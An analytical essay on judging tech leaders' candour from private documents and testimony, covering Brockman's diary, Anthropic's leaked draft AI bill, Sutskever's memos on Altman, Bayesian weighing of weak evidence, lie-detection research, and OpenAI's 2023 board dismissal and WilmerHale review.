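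The lawyers also cut short Brockman's prediction that Musk could fairly say "we weren't honest with him" about the founders still wanting a for-profit. They left out his last words, "just without him", which suggest that Musk had known about, and perhaps wanted, a for-profit that included him. The full quotation is still an admission, because Brockman expected Musk to have a fair complaint.

The fuller context only partly helps OpenAI. Brockman wrote in the same notes that "the true answer is that we want him out", and OpenAI concedes that the others privately considered removing Musk from the board. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that Brockman said the line about stealing the nonprofit referred to that possibility. They did not remove Musk, and he left in February 2018. OpenAI's extract also has a gap just after the line about not being honest. The text resumes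 partway through an account of a meeting with Musk, so readers cannot see how the meeting began or what the others told him.

The main thing missing from Brockman's diary is what he and Altman told Musk. Gonzalez Rogers noted that both men had given assurances about the nonprofit structure in late 2017 and early 2018. *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Xu, 2026) reported Brockman's testimony that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. The November entry is evidence of Brockman's honesty if he gave Musk the guarded statement he had planned. But if he said flatly that he was committed, it is strong evidence that he knew he was misleading Musk, because he had already written down why he should not say that.

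Musk's lawyer also used the diary to attack Brockman's motives. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that the lawyer questioned him about a 2017 line, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman had just testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. He said that in such passages he was trying to work out what would satisfy him in his working life. In another entry, he wrote that he would be happy not to get rich from OpenAI, as long as nobody else did.

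A private diary is good evidence of what was on someone's mind, since the writer has nobody to impress. It is weaker evidence of what the writer decided, because people use diaries to try out thoughts they later drop. The $1 billion line shows that Brockman wanted to be rich, as many people do, but it doesn't show that he chose a corporate structure for that reason. The size of his stake in 2026 is not evidence of his motives in 2017, because he could not have known then what it would be worth.

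The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* called Brockman's diary a "star witness". Musk could use it at trial because Brockman was a defendant. Brockman could not as easily introduce other entries in his own favour. He would have needed the completeness rule or the hearsay exception for a present state of mind. The jury never had to choose between the two readings of the diary, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

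### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

Brockman wrote his own diary, but critics also infer leaders' intentions from documents the leaders may not have written. In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices, and critics used it to judge what the company's leaders really wanted.

The draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

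Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found Anthropic's draft AI bill much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act and thought it read like "Anthropic's business interests winning out over its purported safety concerns". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that the company said it would revise the text.

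On 7 December Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that he had never read the legislative text his team had made from the company's policy framework. He explained that some congressional offices had asked to see the framework in legislative language, and his team had gone too far by making it look like a complete bill. He said the wording on overriding state law was also too broad. He accepted responsibility for both mistakes but said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

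A company document is good evidence of its leader's intentions if he wrote it, told its writers what to put in it, approved it knowing what it contained, or endorsed it afterwards. Amodei wrote that in 2024 he personally drafted several alternative structures for SB 1047, an earlier California AI safety bill, and most of a letter proposing amendments, and contacted the governor. For a serious legislative effort he would have read every word twice, as he did then, according to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). The 2024 papers should therefore show a lot about what he wanted, while the 2026 draft mainly shows what his policy staff thought the company would accept.

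Courts make a similar distinction. Like the minutes in the wolf case, the draft would probably count as Anthropic's own statement in a lawsuit against the company, but not automatically as Amodei's in one against him personally.

The company's earlier statements make Amodei's account harder to assess. In October a spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented proposals Anthropic had been making since June, and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, then described the draft as a translation of the company's ideas that left out some of what the company ultimately wanted. By December Amodei was calling it less than a first draft. These statements do not strictly contradict one another, since someone can support a set of policies and regret the wording of a bill based on them. But anyone who read the October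 statement would have thought Anthropic wanted Congress to pass something very like this text.

The purpose of the draft is also disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argued that people who circulate a bill show what they are asking for, even if they would privately prefer something better. On that view, the draft reveals a compromise Anthropic would accept. This is a reasonable inference about the company, but whether it applies to Amodei depends on what he knew.

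His statement that he had not read the bill is a factual claim that a director can check. The company's file system may record who opened the document, and his inbox would show whether anyone sent it to him. Neither would be conclusive, because he could have approved the main terms in a meeting or from a one-page summary. It would be more useful to find the instruction he or his deputies gave the team, and to ask who agreed to send the result to Congress. The team exceeded its task if it was told to draft some sample clauses, but not if it was told to write a bill.

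He had an obvious reason to distance himself from an unpopular document. But admitting that he had not read the draft was embarrassing, and people seldom invent details that make them look careless unless the alternative looks worse. His post drew new criticism, mostly from people asking why the head of a private AI company should be designing American law, and at least one of them also criticized him for not reading the draft.

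We can learn something about Amodei from the draft bill even if he is right. He stands by the policy framework, so the parts of the bill that match it reflect his views whether or not he read them. Any parts that differ, as he says the part on state law does, are evidence about the people who drafted the bill and how closely he supervised them.

### The sources behind Sutskever's memos

Ilya Sutskever wrote the 2023 memo about Altman, but much of its content came from someone else. In October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer went through the memo with him and asked where he had learned each thing and whom he had spoken to.

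| Claim in the memo | Where Sutskever got it | Whether he checked |
|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, relating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive | He did not ask Lightcap |
| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | He did not ask Brockman |
| Altman lied to Murati about Kwon's view of the safety review | Murati and her screenshots | He did not ask Kwon |
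| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati gave him critical feedback | Material that included Murati's screenshots | He did not ask Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between the two |
| Altman told Sutskever and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how OpenAI would be run | His own dealings with Altman, for his half of the story | He was a witness to that half |

In the published parts of his testimony, Sutskever identified no claim that he had checked with the other people it concerned. Murati was also his source for the claim that Altman had set her and Daniela Amodei against each other, so he was relying on one party to a quarrel. When the lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had "fully believed" what Murati told him.

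He had included the exchange with Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo under a heading that accused Altman of lying. He testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it there. "But back then, I thought I knew it," he said. The screenshot supported a claim that Altman's statement was false, but not the heading's accusation that he had lied.

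The Y Combinator claim reached the directors through at least three retellings, from Lightcap to Murati, from Murati to Sutskever, and from Sutskever to the directors. If each retelling has a 90% chance of preserving the meaning, the chance that all three did is about 73%, even if Lightcap knew the facts firsthand. In court, each retelling would need its own ground for admission under the hearsay rule. A judge might well admit the whole chain against OpenAI because all three were its employees, but that would not make the claim more accurate.

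A claim can pass through several people and still be broadly right. Y Combinator founders and partners later told reporters that the partners' mistrust had led to Altman's removal. Altman says nobody fired him, and Paul Graham, a co-founder, has said publicly that he only wanted Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI. The directors could have learned of this disagreement in 2023 by calling Graham.

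Sutskever said he had been "pretty careful" with the memo, and he was careful in one respect, because he suggested that the directors talk to particular people, including the research executive Bob McGrew. He did not know whether any of them had, and he did not recall discussing follow-up with them. Interviews would have made it harder to keep the matter from Altman. That may be why nobody pressed for them, although Sutskever did not give that reason.

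He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He added that second-hand knowledge could be very useful, but that it was "an invitation for further investigation". He also said he had learned no facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, so he was criticising his own method and not withdrawing the accusation.

Sutskever's testimony needs the same scrutiny as his memo. The lawyer questioning him represented OpenAI, which wanted the memo to look weak. He also still had a financial interest in the company and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. But his answers about whether he spoke to Kwon, Lightcap or Yoon are easier to believe than most of what he had written about Altman at second hand, because they concern a simple matter of fact, each of the three could contradict him, and the answers made him look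 careless.

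## Judging a leader's reliability from many messages

The New Yorker's reporters read both Sutskever's memos and Dario Amodei's notes, and found a long series of smaller incidents, none of them decisive. For example, Altman allegedly offered the same job to two people and told contradictory stories about who should appear on a live stream. Either incident could be the result of poor organisation, but it is hard to decide how much many such incidents prove together.

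### Combining weak evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. With the hypothetical figures used earlier, Jason Kwon's reply about GPT-4 Turbo had a ratio of 17 in favour of the lawyers not having cleared the model, but only about 1.1 in favour of Altman having invented the clearance.

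To combine several pieces of evidence, a director converts her starting estimate into odds and multiplies by the ratio for each piece. Suppose she starts with a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that the chief executive routinely misleads the board. She then hears of three incidents, each three times as likely if he routinely misleads the board as if he doesn't. Multiplying 1/4 by 3 three times gives odds of 6.75 to 1, or a probability of about 87%.

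Now suppose she learns that two of the incidents depend on the same colleague's word, so she counts them as one. She also learns that people found the incidents by searching his messages for trouble, so she cuts each remaining ratio from 3 to 1.5. Her odds become 1/4 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 0.56 to 1, which is 36%. That is still nearly twice her starting estimate and a good reason to investigate, but it is far below the 87% she reached before she knew where the incidents came from.

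### Shared sources

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the incidents are independent, meaning that an error about one would not make an error about the others more likely. Mira Murati was the source for most of the claims that OpenAI's lawyer raised with Sutskever, so if she had misjudged Altman, several of those claims could be wrong for the same reason. Counting everything from one witness as a single item slightly undercounts the evidence, because she could have misread one episode and been right about another, but it is much more accurate than counting each story in full.

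Witnesses can also influence each other. Someone who has heard that a colleague can't be trusted is more likely to interpret an ambiguous remark as a lie, and may then pass on the story as new evidence. One researcher told the New Yorker that before joining OpenAI he had heard "vague rumors" of this kind about Altman.

The case against Altman has several separate sources. Helen Toner relied on the safety panel's paperwork, and Kwon wrote his own reply. Amodei and Sutskever were never close friends, according to the New Yorker, but reached similar conclusions. Complaints also came from Altman's earlier workplaces. According to Keach Hagey's biography, groups of senior employees at Loopt, his first company, twice asked the board to remove him. A Loopt board member denied that these attempts were serious. A director could reasonably treat all this as perhaps five or six independent items, however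 many pages it fills.

### How many messages somebody searched

Suppose that one in 100 of an honest executive's statements looks false when checked, against three in 100 for an executive who routinely misleads people. If a director picks one statement at random and it looks false, that result is three times as likely with the misleading executive as with the honest one. If a critic instead searches 100 statements and reports finding one that looks false, the evidence is much weaker, because he had a 63% chance of finding at least one from the honest executive and a 95% chance from the misleading one, a ratio of 1.5. If he searched 300 statements, the ratio falls to about 1.05.

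The director needs to know how many of the other 99 statements looked false. If none did, the result is evidence in the executive's favour, and the director's estimate should fall from 20% to 9%. If three of the 100 looked false, it should rise to 48%.

Nobody has published such a count for Altman. The public does not know how many messages Murati and Sutskever passed over because they showed nothing wrong, or how many kept promises Amodei did not write down. A company defending its chief executive can be just as selective by listing only the promises he kept.

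### The starting rate

People who judge a leader by how bad the incidents look often forget to ask how common the behaviour is among comparable leaders. Nobody has measured how often chief executives mislead safety boards. The nearest research is about companies that mislead investors, and researchers have to account for frauds that nobody caught.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud goes undetected by studying the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. About a fifth of large listed American companies used Andersen in 2001. After the Enron scandal they had to find new auditors, while journalists and investors searched them for further frauds. Earlier studies had found Andersen's clients no worse than other companies, so if more frauds were found among them than elsewhere, the difference shows how much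 fraud normally stays hidden.

On this evidence, only about a third of frauds are detected in normal times. Dyck and colleagues divided the rate of detected fraud by the chance of detection and estimated that 10% of large public companies commit alleged securities fraud in an average year (95% confidence interval 7% to 14%). About 41% misreport their finances in some way, not counting clerical errors. These estimates are conservative, because the extra scrutiny probably did not reveal everything. They also do not establish intent, because the fraud cases settled before any verdict. *Fraud Power Laws* cites a 2018 estimate by Anastasia Zakolyukina that 10% to 22% of firms misreport each year.

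A starting rate of 20% is therefore defensible but uncertain. A company's accounts differ from a chief executive's remarks to his directors, and a company can misreport once without doing so routinely. However, Dyck and colleagues cite a finding that companies start more frauds during booms, when monitoring is weaker and the gains from cheating are larger, and the AI industry is in a boom. The choice of starting rate strongly affects the result.

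| Starting estimate | Three independent incidents, ratio 3 each | Two independent incidents, ratio 1.5 each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59% | 11% |
| 10% | 75% | 20% |
| 20% | 87% | 36% |
| 40% | 95% | 60% |

Two directors could read the same memo, make no mistakes and still reach estimates of 11% and 60%. It would help them to state their starting estimates before they argue about the memo, since they may disagree about those rather than the memo.

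### Rival explanations

Strong evidence that a leader is unreliable may be only weak evidence that he is dishonest. People who know Altman have explained the complaints about him in several ways.

Sutskever thought Altman was deceiving people deliberately. His memo begins with a list of Altman's habits, and the first is "Lying". The evidence that best fits this view is that Altman apparently gave different people assurances that were hard to reconcile. The New Yorker reported that while Altman was becoming chief executive, he assured some researchers that Greg Brockman would have less authority but also agreed, without telling them, to resign if Brockman and Sutskever both thought it necessary. Altman disputes this account and says he took the job only because he was asked to. Brockman called the arrangement informal and said Altman had proposed it himself, for altruistic reasons.

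Altman attributes the criticism to his having been "too much of a conflict avoider", especially early in his career. Some of Sutskever's testimony supports this explanation. According to the memo, Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these terms. Someone who hates saying no would do the same. But a person can also lie deliberately to avoid conflict. If Altman wanted to avoid an argument about a safety review, and so told Murati that the lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo, the board would have been no better off than if he had another motive.

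Sue Yoon, a former OpenAI director, thinks that Altman believes what he says. She told the New Yorker that he was "not this Machiavellian villain" but was too caught up in his own self-belief. Mark Jacobstein, who worked with him at Loopt, told Hagey that Altman blurred together what he thought he might accomplish and what he had already accomplished. Such over-optimism explains his forecasts well. Officials in the Biden administration, for example, recalled him claiming that an extensive network of fusion reactors would power the AI boom by 2026. It explains his statement about the GPT-4 features less convincingly, because whether the panel had approved them was a matter of fact, though an optimist might hear "nearly done" as "done".

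Faulty memory could account for some of the disputes. The New Yorker printed at least five replies in which Altman did not recall a conversation, or did not recall it as others did. That is plausible for a busy man asked about events several years old, but if he had forgotten by 2026 what he said in 2019, that would not explain why he said it. His critics forget things too. Sutskever testified that he could not remember exactly what Adam D'Angelo had said when asking for screenshots, or Kwon's job title at the time.

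Finally, many of the accusers have interests of their own. Amodei, Murati, Musk and Sutskever have all founded AI companies since leaving OpenAI, and Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) describes an "intense rivalry" between Amodei's company and Altman's. Sutskever also testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and waiting for a board majority that was not obviously friendly with Altman.

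This is a good reason to check what the accusers say, but it does not explain all their claims. Amodei wrote at least some of his notes while he still worked at OpenAI, Murati's exchange with Kwon took place before she started a company, and Kwon still works for Altman. Some accusers may have become competitors because they had stopped trusting him, in which case the rivalry is partly a result of the behaviour they complain about. Some of Altman's defenders also have an interest, because they have invested in OpenAI.

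Several of these explanations may be true at once. A director can partly tell them apart by working out what she would expect to see if each were true.

| Explanation | What she should expect to find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate deception | False statements that benefit him, mostly where he thinks nobody will check | Errors that hurt him; corrections he volunteers |
| Avoiding conflict | Each person hears what that person wants to hear | False statements to people who had raised no objection |
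| Over-optimism | Errors about the future or about unfinished work, and the same story for everyone | False statements about finished events that he knew about |
| Faulty memory | Errors in both directions, and more of them about older events | He forgets only what is inconvenient |
| Accusers' interests | Complaints that come from rivals and begin after a quarrel | Records from before the quarrel; complaints from people with nothing to gain |

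One false statement about a past approval could fit almost any row. A reader needs a good number of errors, with dates and details, to tell the rows apart.

### Face-to-face impressions

Some directors would rather judge an executive's honesty in person. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

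People asked to spot lies recognised 47% of them, but they also mistook 39% of true statements for lies. A feeling that someone is lying therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. If a director thinks there is a 20% chance that a statement is a lie and the executive then strikes her as dishonest, she should raise her estimate to 23%. If he strikes her as honest, she should lower it to 18%.

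The people in these experiments judged strangers, usually from a clip of about a minute. A director who has known an executive for years might do better, or might do worse because she likes him. Professional experience does not seem to help much. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, reviewed 108 studies and found that police officers, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than other people. Confident people were also no more accurate than hesitant ones, so a board should not defer to whichever director feels surest.

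Some people look more honest than others. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports an analysis by Bond and DePaulo in which people believed credible-looking liars more often than truth-tellers who did not look credible. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found that people strongly associate seeming incompetent with deception, which gives a polished speaker an advantage. Bond and DePaulo also found that people look more deceptive when they are keen to be believed, so an honest executive trying to keep his job may look dishonest.

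A technology executive who has worked with Altman called him "unbelievably persuasive". If that is right, a meeting with him is a particularly poor test of his honesty, because he could be convincing whether or not he was telling the truth. A meeting is still useful for getting him to make specific claims that somebody can check afterwards.

### Software that looks for lies

Researchers have also tried to detect deception from executives' choice of words. Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, collected 29,663 transcripts of 2003–2007 earnings calls, in which executives discuss quarterly results with financial analysts. They labelled a call deceptive if the company later corrected that quarter's accounts and the correction looked serious. They labelled between 1.6% and 13.6% of the 17,150 samples of chief executives' speech as deceptive,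 depending on how strictly they defined "serious".

They then built statistical models from categories of words and tested them on calls not used to build them. The models did 6% to 16% better than a random guess. On calls labelled deceptive, chief executives used more extremely positive words, fewer words expressing anxiety and fewer references to shareholder value. But labelling a call deceptive assumed that the executives knew the accounts were wrong. If some did not, the models were partly detecting how executives talk at companies with poor accounting.

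Two studies from late 2026 suggest that newer AI has not solved the problem. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports on software that classifies statements as true or deceptive. Average accuracy was 74.4% when half the statements were lies, well above what people achieve unaided, but large language models had not improved on older methods. About two-fifths of the reports used tasks built around fake reviews, which are not much like a chief executive's messages, and only 12% used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify.

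Even lie-detection software with 74% accuracy would not be much use for searching an executive's messages. If 20 of his 1,000 messages contained a lie, and the software correctly classified 74.4% of both the lies and the honest messages, it would flag about 15 lies and 251 honest messages. Only one flagged message in 18 would contain a lie, and a director who read only the flagged messages would get a terrible impression of him.

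*Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (Efe, Sapra and Ahmed, 2026) applied a stricter test to earnings calls. It matched 109 calls that came before a company corrected its accounts with 218 calls from similar companies that made no correction, and measured how often a model rated a call from the first group as riskier than one from the second. Guessing would score 0.5. A model that read the transcripts scored 0.628, while one that used only public facts, such as the company's size, losses and late filings, scored 0.651. Adding the transcripts to the public facts produced no detectable gain, although the sample was too small to rule one out.

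A large language model scored slightly higher, at 0.665, on transcripts with names removed. But when asked to identify the company behind each transcript, it gave the exact stock ticker 66% of the time. It scored 0.651 when given only the company's name and the date of the call. The model came out in 2026, after all the corrections, so it may have learned the outcomes in training.

If a director pastes Altman's messages into a chatbot and asks whether he is lying, the answer might mostly repeat what journalists have already written. Press coverage of his dismissal is very likely in the chatbot's training data, and removing his name from the messages would not hide who he is. A chatbot is more useful for finding every message that mentions a particular safety review, so the director can read them herself.

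### A log of checkable statements

A board can avoid many of these difficulties by keeping a log of what an executive tells it. For each statement, the board's secretary enters the wording, record and checking date from the checking procedure. Afterwards the secretary notes whether the statement was true and complete, whom any error favoured, and whether the executive corrected it before anyone asked.

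The board should decide in advance which statements to log, such as every factual claim or dated promise on which a vote depends, so that nobody can pick only the worst examples or only the best. The board should keep the same log for other senior executives. A chief executive who is right 85% of the time looks bad if his colleagues are right 97% of the time, and ordinary if they are right 86% of the time. OpenAI's directors could log Altman's promise of employee-like access for evaluators, once it has a date, and Anthropic's could log Amodei's statement that he had not read the draft bill.

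A short log of an executive's statements is weak evidence of their reliability. Suppose a good executive's statements prove true and complete 95% of the time and a poor one's 80%, and the board wants to tell which kind it has.

| Entries | Failures that would prompt concern | Chance of wrongly suspecting the good executive | Chance of missing the poor one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 or more | 9% | 38% |
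| 20 | 3 or more | 8% | 21% |
| 40 | 5 or more | 5% | 8% |
| 100 | 11 or more | 1% | 1% |

With ten entries, the board would miss the poor executive more than a third of the time. With about 40, the log becomes a reasonable guide, although a borderline result is still hard to interpret. If the directors initially put the chance that he is the poor kind at 20%, two failures in 40 lower it to below 1% and eight raise it to almost 99%. Five raise it only to 38%, so the directors would need more entries.

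A board that meets six times a year and records four checkable statements per meeting would have 24 entries after a year and 40 after 20 months. If OpenAI's directors had started recording at that rate in December 2022, when Toner asked for the panel's paperwork, they would have had about 22 entries by the time they dismissed Altman. A board that needs a record sooner can check every factual claim, or a random sample of them, in the past two years of minutes.

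The entries also need to be independent. If an executive makes six claims about a project based on one mistaken report, the board has learned about only one error. A plain count gives a wrong hiring date the same weight as a wrong safety approval. The board can mark the safety claims and count them separately, but it would then need about 40 safety claims.

An executive who knows about the log may protect his score by making easy claims or by being vague. The secretary should also record each time he declines to be specific. Directors can also choose some of the statements they check after he has made them, without telling him which, so that it is harder for him to be careful only about those.

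The failures can also be evidence of motive. If honest mistakes were equally likely to help or hurt him, there would be only a 3% chance that five in a row all helped him. Such a run would be evidence against faulty memory, but it could still come from over-optimism rather than deception, since an optimist's mistakes also tend to help him. To tell those two apart, the directors need to know what he had heard before he spoke, and they can use the log to limit their request for his messages to a few dates and subjects.

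## Acting on the evidence in the 2023 dismissal, the law-firm review and the 2026 trial

A board that has judged its chief executive unreliable still has to act on that judgement and persuade others that it is right. OpenAI's directors tried to do so in November 2023. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed their decision that winter, and lawyers argued over it in Elon Musk's lawsuit in April and May 2026. Only the directors announced a conclusion about Sam Altman's candour, and they gave no evidence for it.

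### The dismissal

On Friday 17 November 2023, Ilya Sutskever invited Altman to a video call and read out a short statement dismissing him. Four of OpenAI's six board members, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had decided to dismiss Altman and to remove Greg Brockman as chairman. Brockman could have kept his job as president, but he resigned within hours.

The four directors' evidence was Sutskever's memos, the paperwork Toner had obtained on GPT-4's features, Jason Kwon's reply about GPT-4 Turbo, and their own experience of learning about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. OpenAI (2023) gave the public only one sentence of explanation, saying that after "a deliberative review process" the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid" with it, which had hindered its work.

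The word "deliberative" overstated how careful the process was. The directors had been talking for weeks but had not put their concerns to Altman. Sutskever later testified that the process "was rushed", which he attributed to the board's inexperience.

### Why the directors said so little

The directors followed legal advice to keep their statement short. The advice is not public, but a company that calls a former executive a liar may have to prove it in a defamation case, and much of what Sutskever had written was second-hand.

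The directors also wanted to protect Mira Murati. Reece (2025) quotes a passage from Keach Hagey's book reporting that they felt unable to reveal that Murati had given them some of their most detailed evidence. Without revealing this, they could not fully explain the dismissal, and Murati did not explain it herself. They had made her interim chief executive and were counting on her to calm the staff, but she soon led them in a revolt.

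Murati stands by the material she gave the directors. But in her deposition she said the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been open about the dismissal, according to live coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). These positions are compatible, because someone can report a problem to directors without wanting them to dismiss anyone over it. The directors should have found out whether she wanted a dismissal before they made her interim chief executive.

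Protecting Murati explains only part of the directors' silence. Toner had asked for the GPT-4 paperwork herself, so the directors could have shown it to senior executives that weekend without exposing any employee. They could also have described how they learned of ChatGPT's launch. Kwon's reply was harder to use because he had sent it to Murati.

Perhaps the directors feared that one or two incidents would look too small. Toner later testified that they acted on "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause". A pattern is hard to explain in a press release, but four or five dated examples would have given people something to assess. In January 2024 the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) still called the reasons for the clash "speculative and vague".

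### How the decision came undone

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, OpenAI's executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said they would quit otherwise. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives warned that without Altman OpenAI would be destroyed, which would be contrary to its mission. He testified that Toner replied, in effect, that letting this happen would be consistent with the mission.

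Her answer was a defensible account of a charity's duty, since OpenAI's nonprofit existed to benefit humanity rather than to preserve a company. But it was unlikely to reassure people whose jobs were at stake. The next month, in an interview that Fortune (2023) summarised, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the directors' goal had been "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission". She also accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to get her to restore Altman.

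Employees had a large financial reason to want Altman back. The investment firm Thrive had been about to lead a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many employees sell shares. Within hours of the dismissal, Thrive put the deal on hold and suggested that it would go ahead only if he returned.

Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and learned of the dismissal moments before it happened. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, could not find out the reason. Reid Hoffman, an OpenAI investor who sat on Microsoft's board, called around to ask about embezzlement or sexual harassment and found nothing. The directors had not accused Altman of either, but they had not said what he had done, so people looked for the usual reasons for a sudden dismissal, found none, and concluded that the board had no good reason.

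Late on Sunday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, which gave OpenAI's staff somewhere to go. Fortune reported that 700 of them threatened to leave on Monday.

While the board stayed silent, Altman's advisers offered their own explanation. Chris Lehane, who now runs OpenAI's global affairs, blamed a coup by effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good and includes many people worried about AI. McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were telling employees by phone about "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

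The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend. Sutskever testified that they held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei about a proposal for Anthropic to take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side had suggested it. He opposed it, and the talks ended quickly over practical obstacles Anthropic raised. A merger with a company run by Altman's critics would have made the talk of a coup more believable.

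Toner said that by then the directors could either undo the dismissal ("Control Z") or watch the company fall apart. On 21 November they agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their board seats, and D'Angelo stayed. The departing directors obtained one important concession, an outside investigation of their allegations.

At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that the vast majority of the company had signed a letter calling for Altman's return. The letter is strong evidence that staff wanted him back, but weak evidence that they thought he was honest. Sutskever and Murati signed it. So did Rosie Campbell, a safety employee, who testified that she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. If, for example, 95% of employees who trusted Altman would have signed, along with 85% of those who did not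 trust him, each signature would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 in favour of the signer trusting him.

Altman called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" in his testimony and said the board had offered him little justification, according to Quartz (2026). His complaint about the process was fair. In a tense call after dismissing him, the directors pressed him to admit to a pattern of deception. People on the call remember him saying, "I can't change my personality." One director took this as an admission that he lied and would keep lying. Altman does not recall the exchange and suggested he might have meant that he tries to be a unifying force. The directors would have learned more by asking who had told him that the safety panel had approved all three GPT-4 features.

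### The WilmerHale review

When Altman returned, he promised staff "an independent review of recent events" overseen by the new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. On 8 December 2023, OpenAI announced that a committee of Taylor and Summers had interviewed several law firms and chosen WilmerHale, which had handled the internal investigations of Enron and WorldCom. Leaving D'Angelo off the committee made sense because he had helped to dismiss Altman and was a witness.

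Taylor, a former Facebook executive, and Summers, a former president of Harvard, got their seats through the deal that brought Altman back. During the negotiations, Altman texted Nadella to propose a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, "and then bret handles the investigation". McCauley testified that when Taylor was considered for a seat earlier, she had worried that he was too deferential to Altman. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

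Removing Altman had nearly emptied the company a few weeks before, and a finding that he had lied to the board would have put even two entirely independent directors under pressure to remove him again. They could have accepted an unwelcome answer more easily if somebody else had commissioned the review.

WilmerHale saw far more evidence than the directors had. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. It found that trust between the board and Altman had broken down, and that the directors had acted hastily, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion" in dismissing him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

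According to the summary of WilmerHale's review, the directors were allowed to dismiss Altman but did not have to. Readers cannot tell from it whether he had misled the board. It mentions no particular statement by him, so they cannot learn what WilmerHale thought about the GPT-4 features, the Indian test or the exchange with Kwon.

WilmerHale concluded that the November announcement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This means the directors gave their real reason for dismissing Altman, but it doesn't establish whether he had been candid with them. They could have sincerely believed that he had not been and been wrong. According to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024), Taylor told reporters that the review had also "concluded the board acted in good faith", which leaves the same question open.

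WilmerHale also found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". Toner had told the Wall Street Journal much the same in December. But this was not a finding that OpenAI had handled safety well. Several of the directors' complaints were about what Altman had told them, or left out, about safety reviews, though they did not necessarily think any product was dangerous.

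After the review, Taylor's committee expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined the board. OpenAI also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for employees.

### No written report

People involved in the review told the New Yorker that WilmerHale never wrote a report and instead briefed Taylor and Summers orally. OODAloop wrote at the time that the lawyers had submitted one, but Taylor has since said the briefings left "no need for a formal written report". A person close to the inquiry said the two directors' personal lawyers had advised against putting the findings in writing. Private companies often avoid written findings to limit their liability, because an opponent in a lawsuit can demand documents.

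Six people close to the review alleged that its design limited transparency. Some said the investigators did not at first contact important figures at the company, and others did not trust the investigators to keep sources anonymous. One employee said the investigators asked him only about "the board drama", not about Altman's history of integrity, and seemed to want to acquit Altman. The New Yorker's reporters wrote that the investigators appeared to have spent much of their effort looking for clear crimes.

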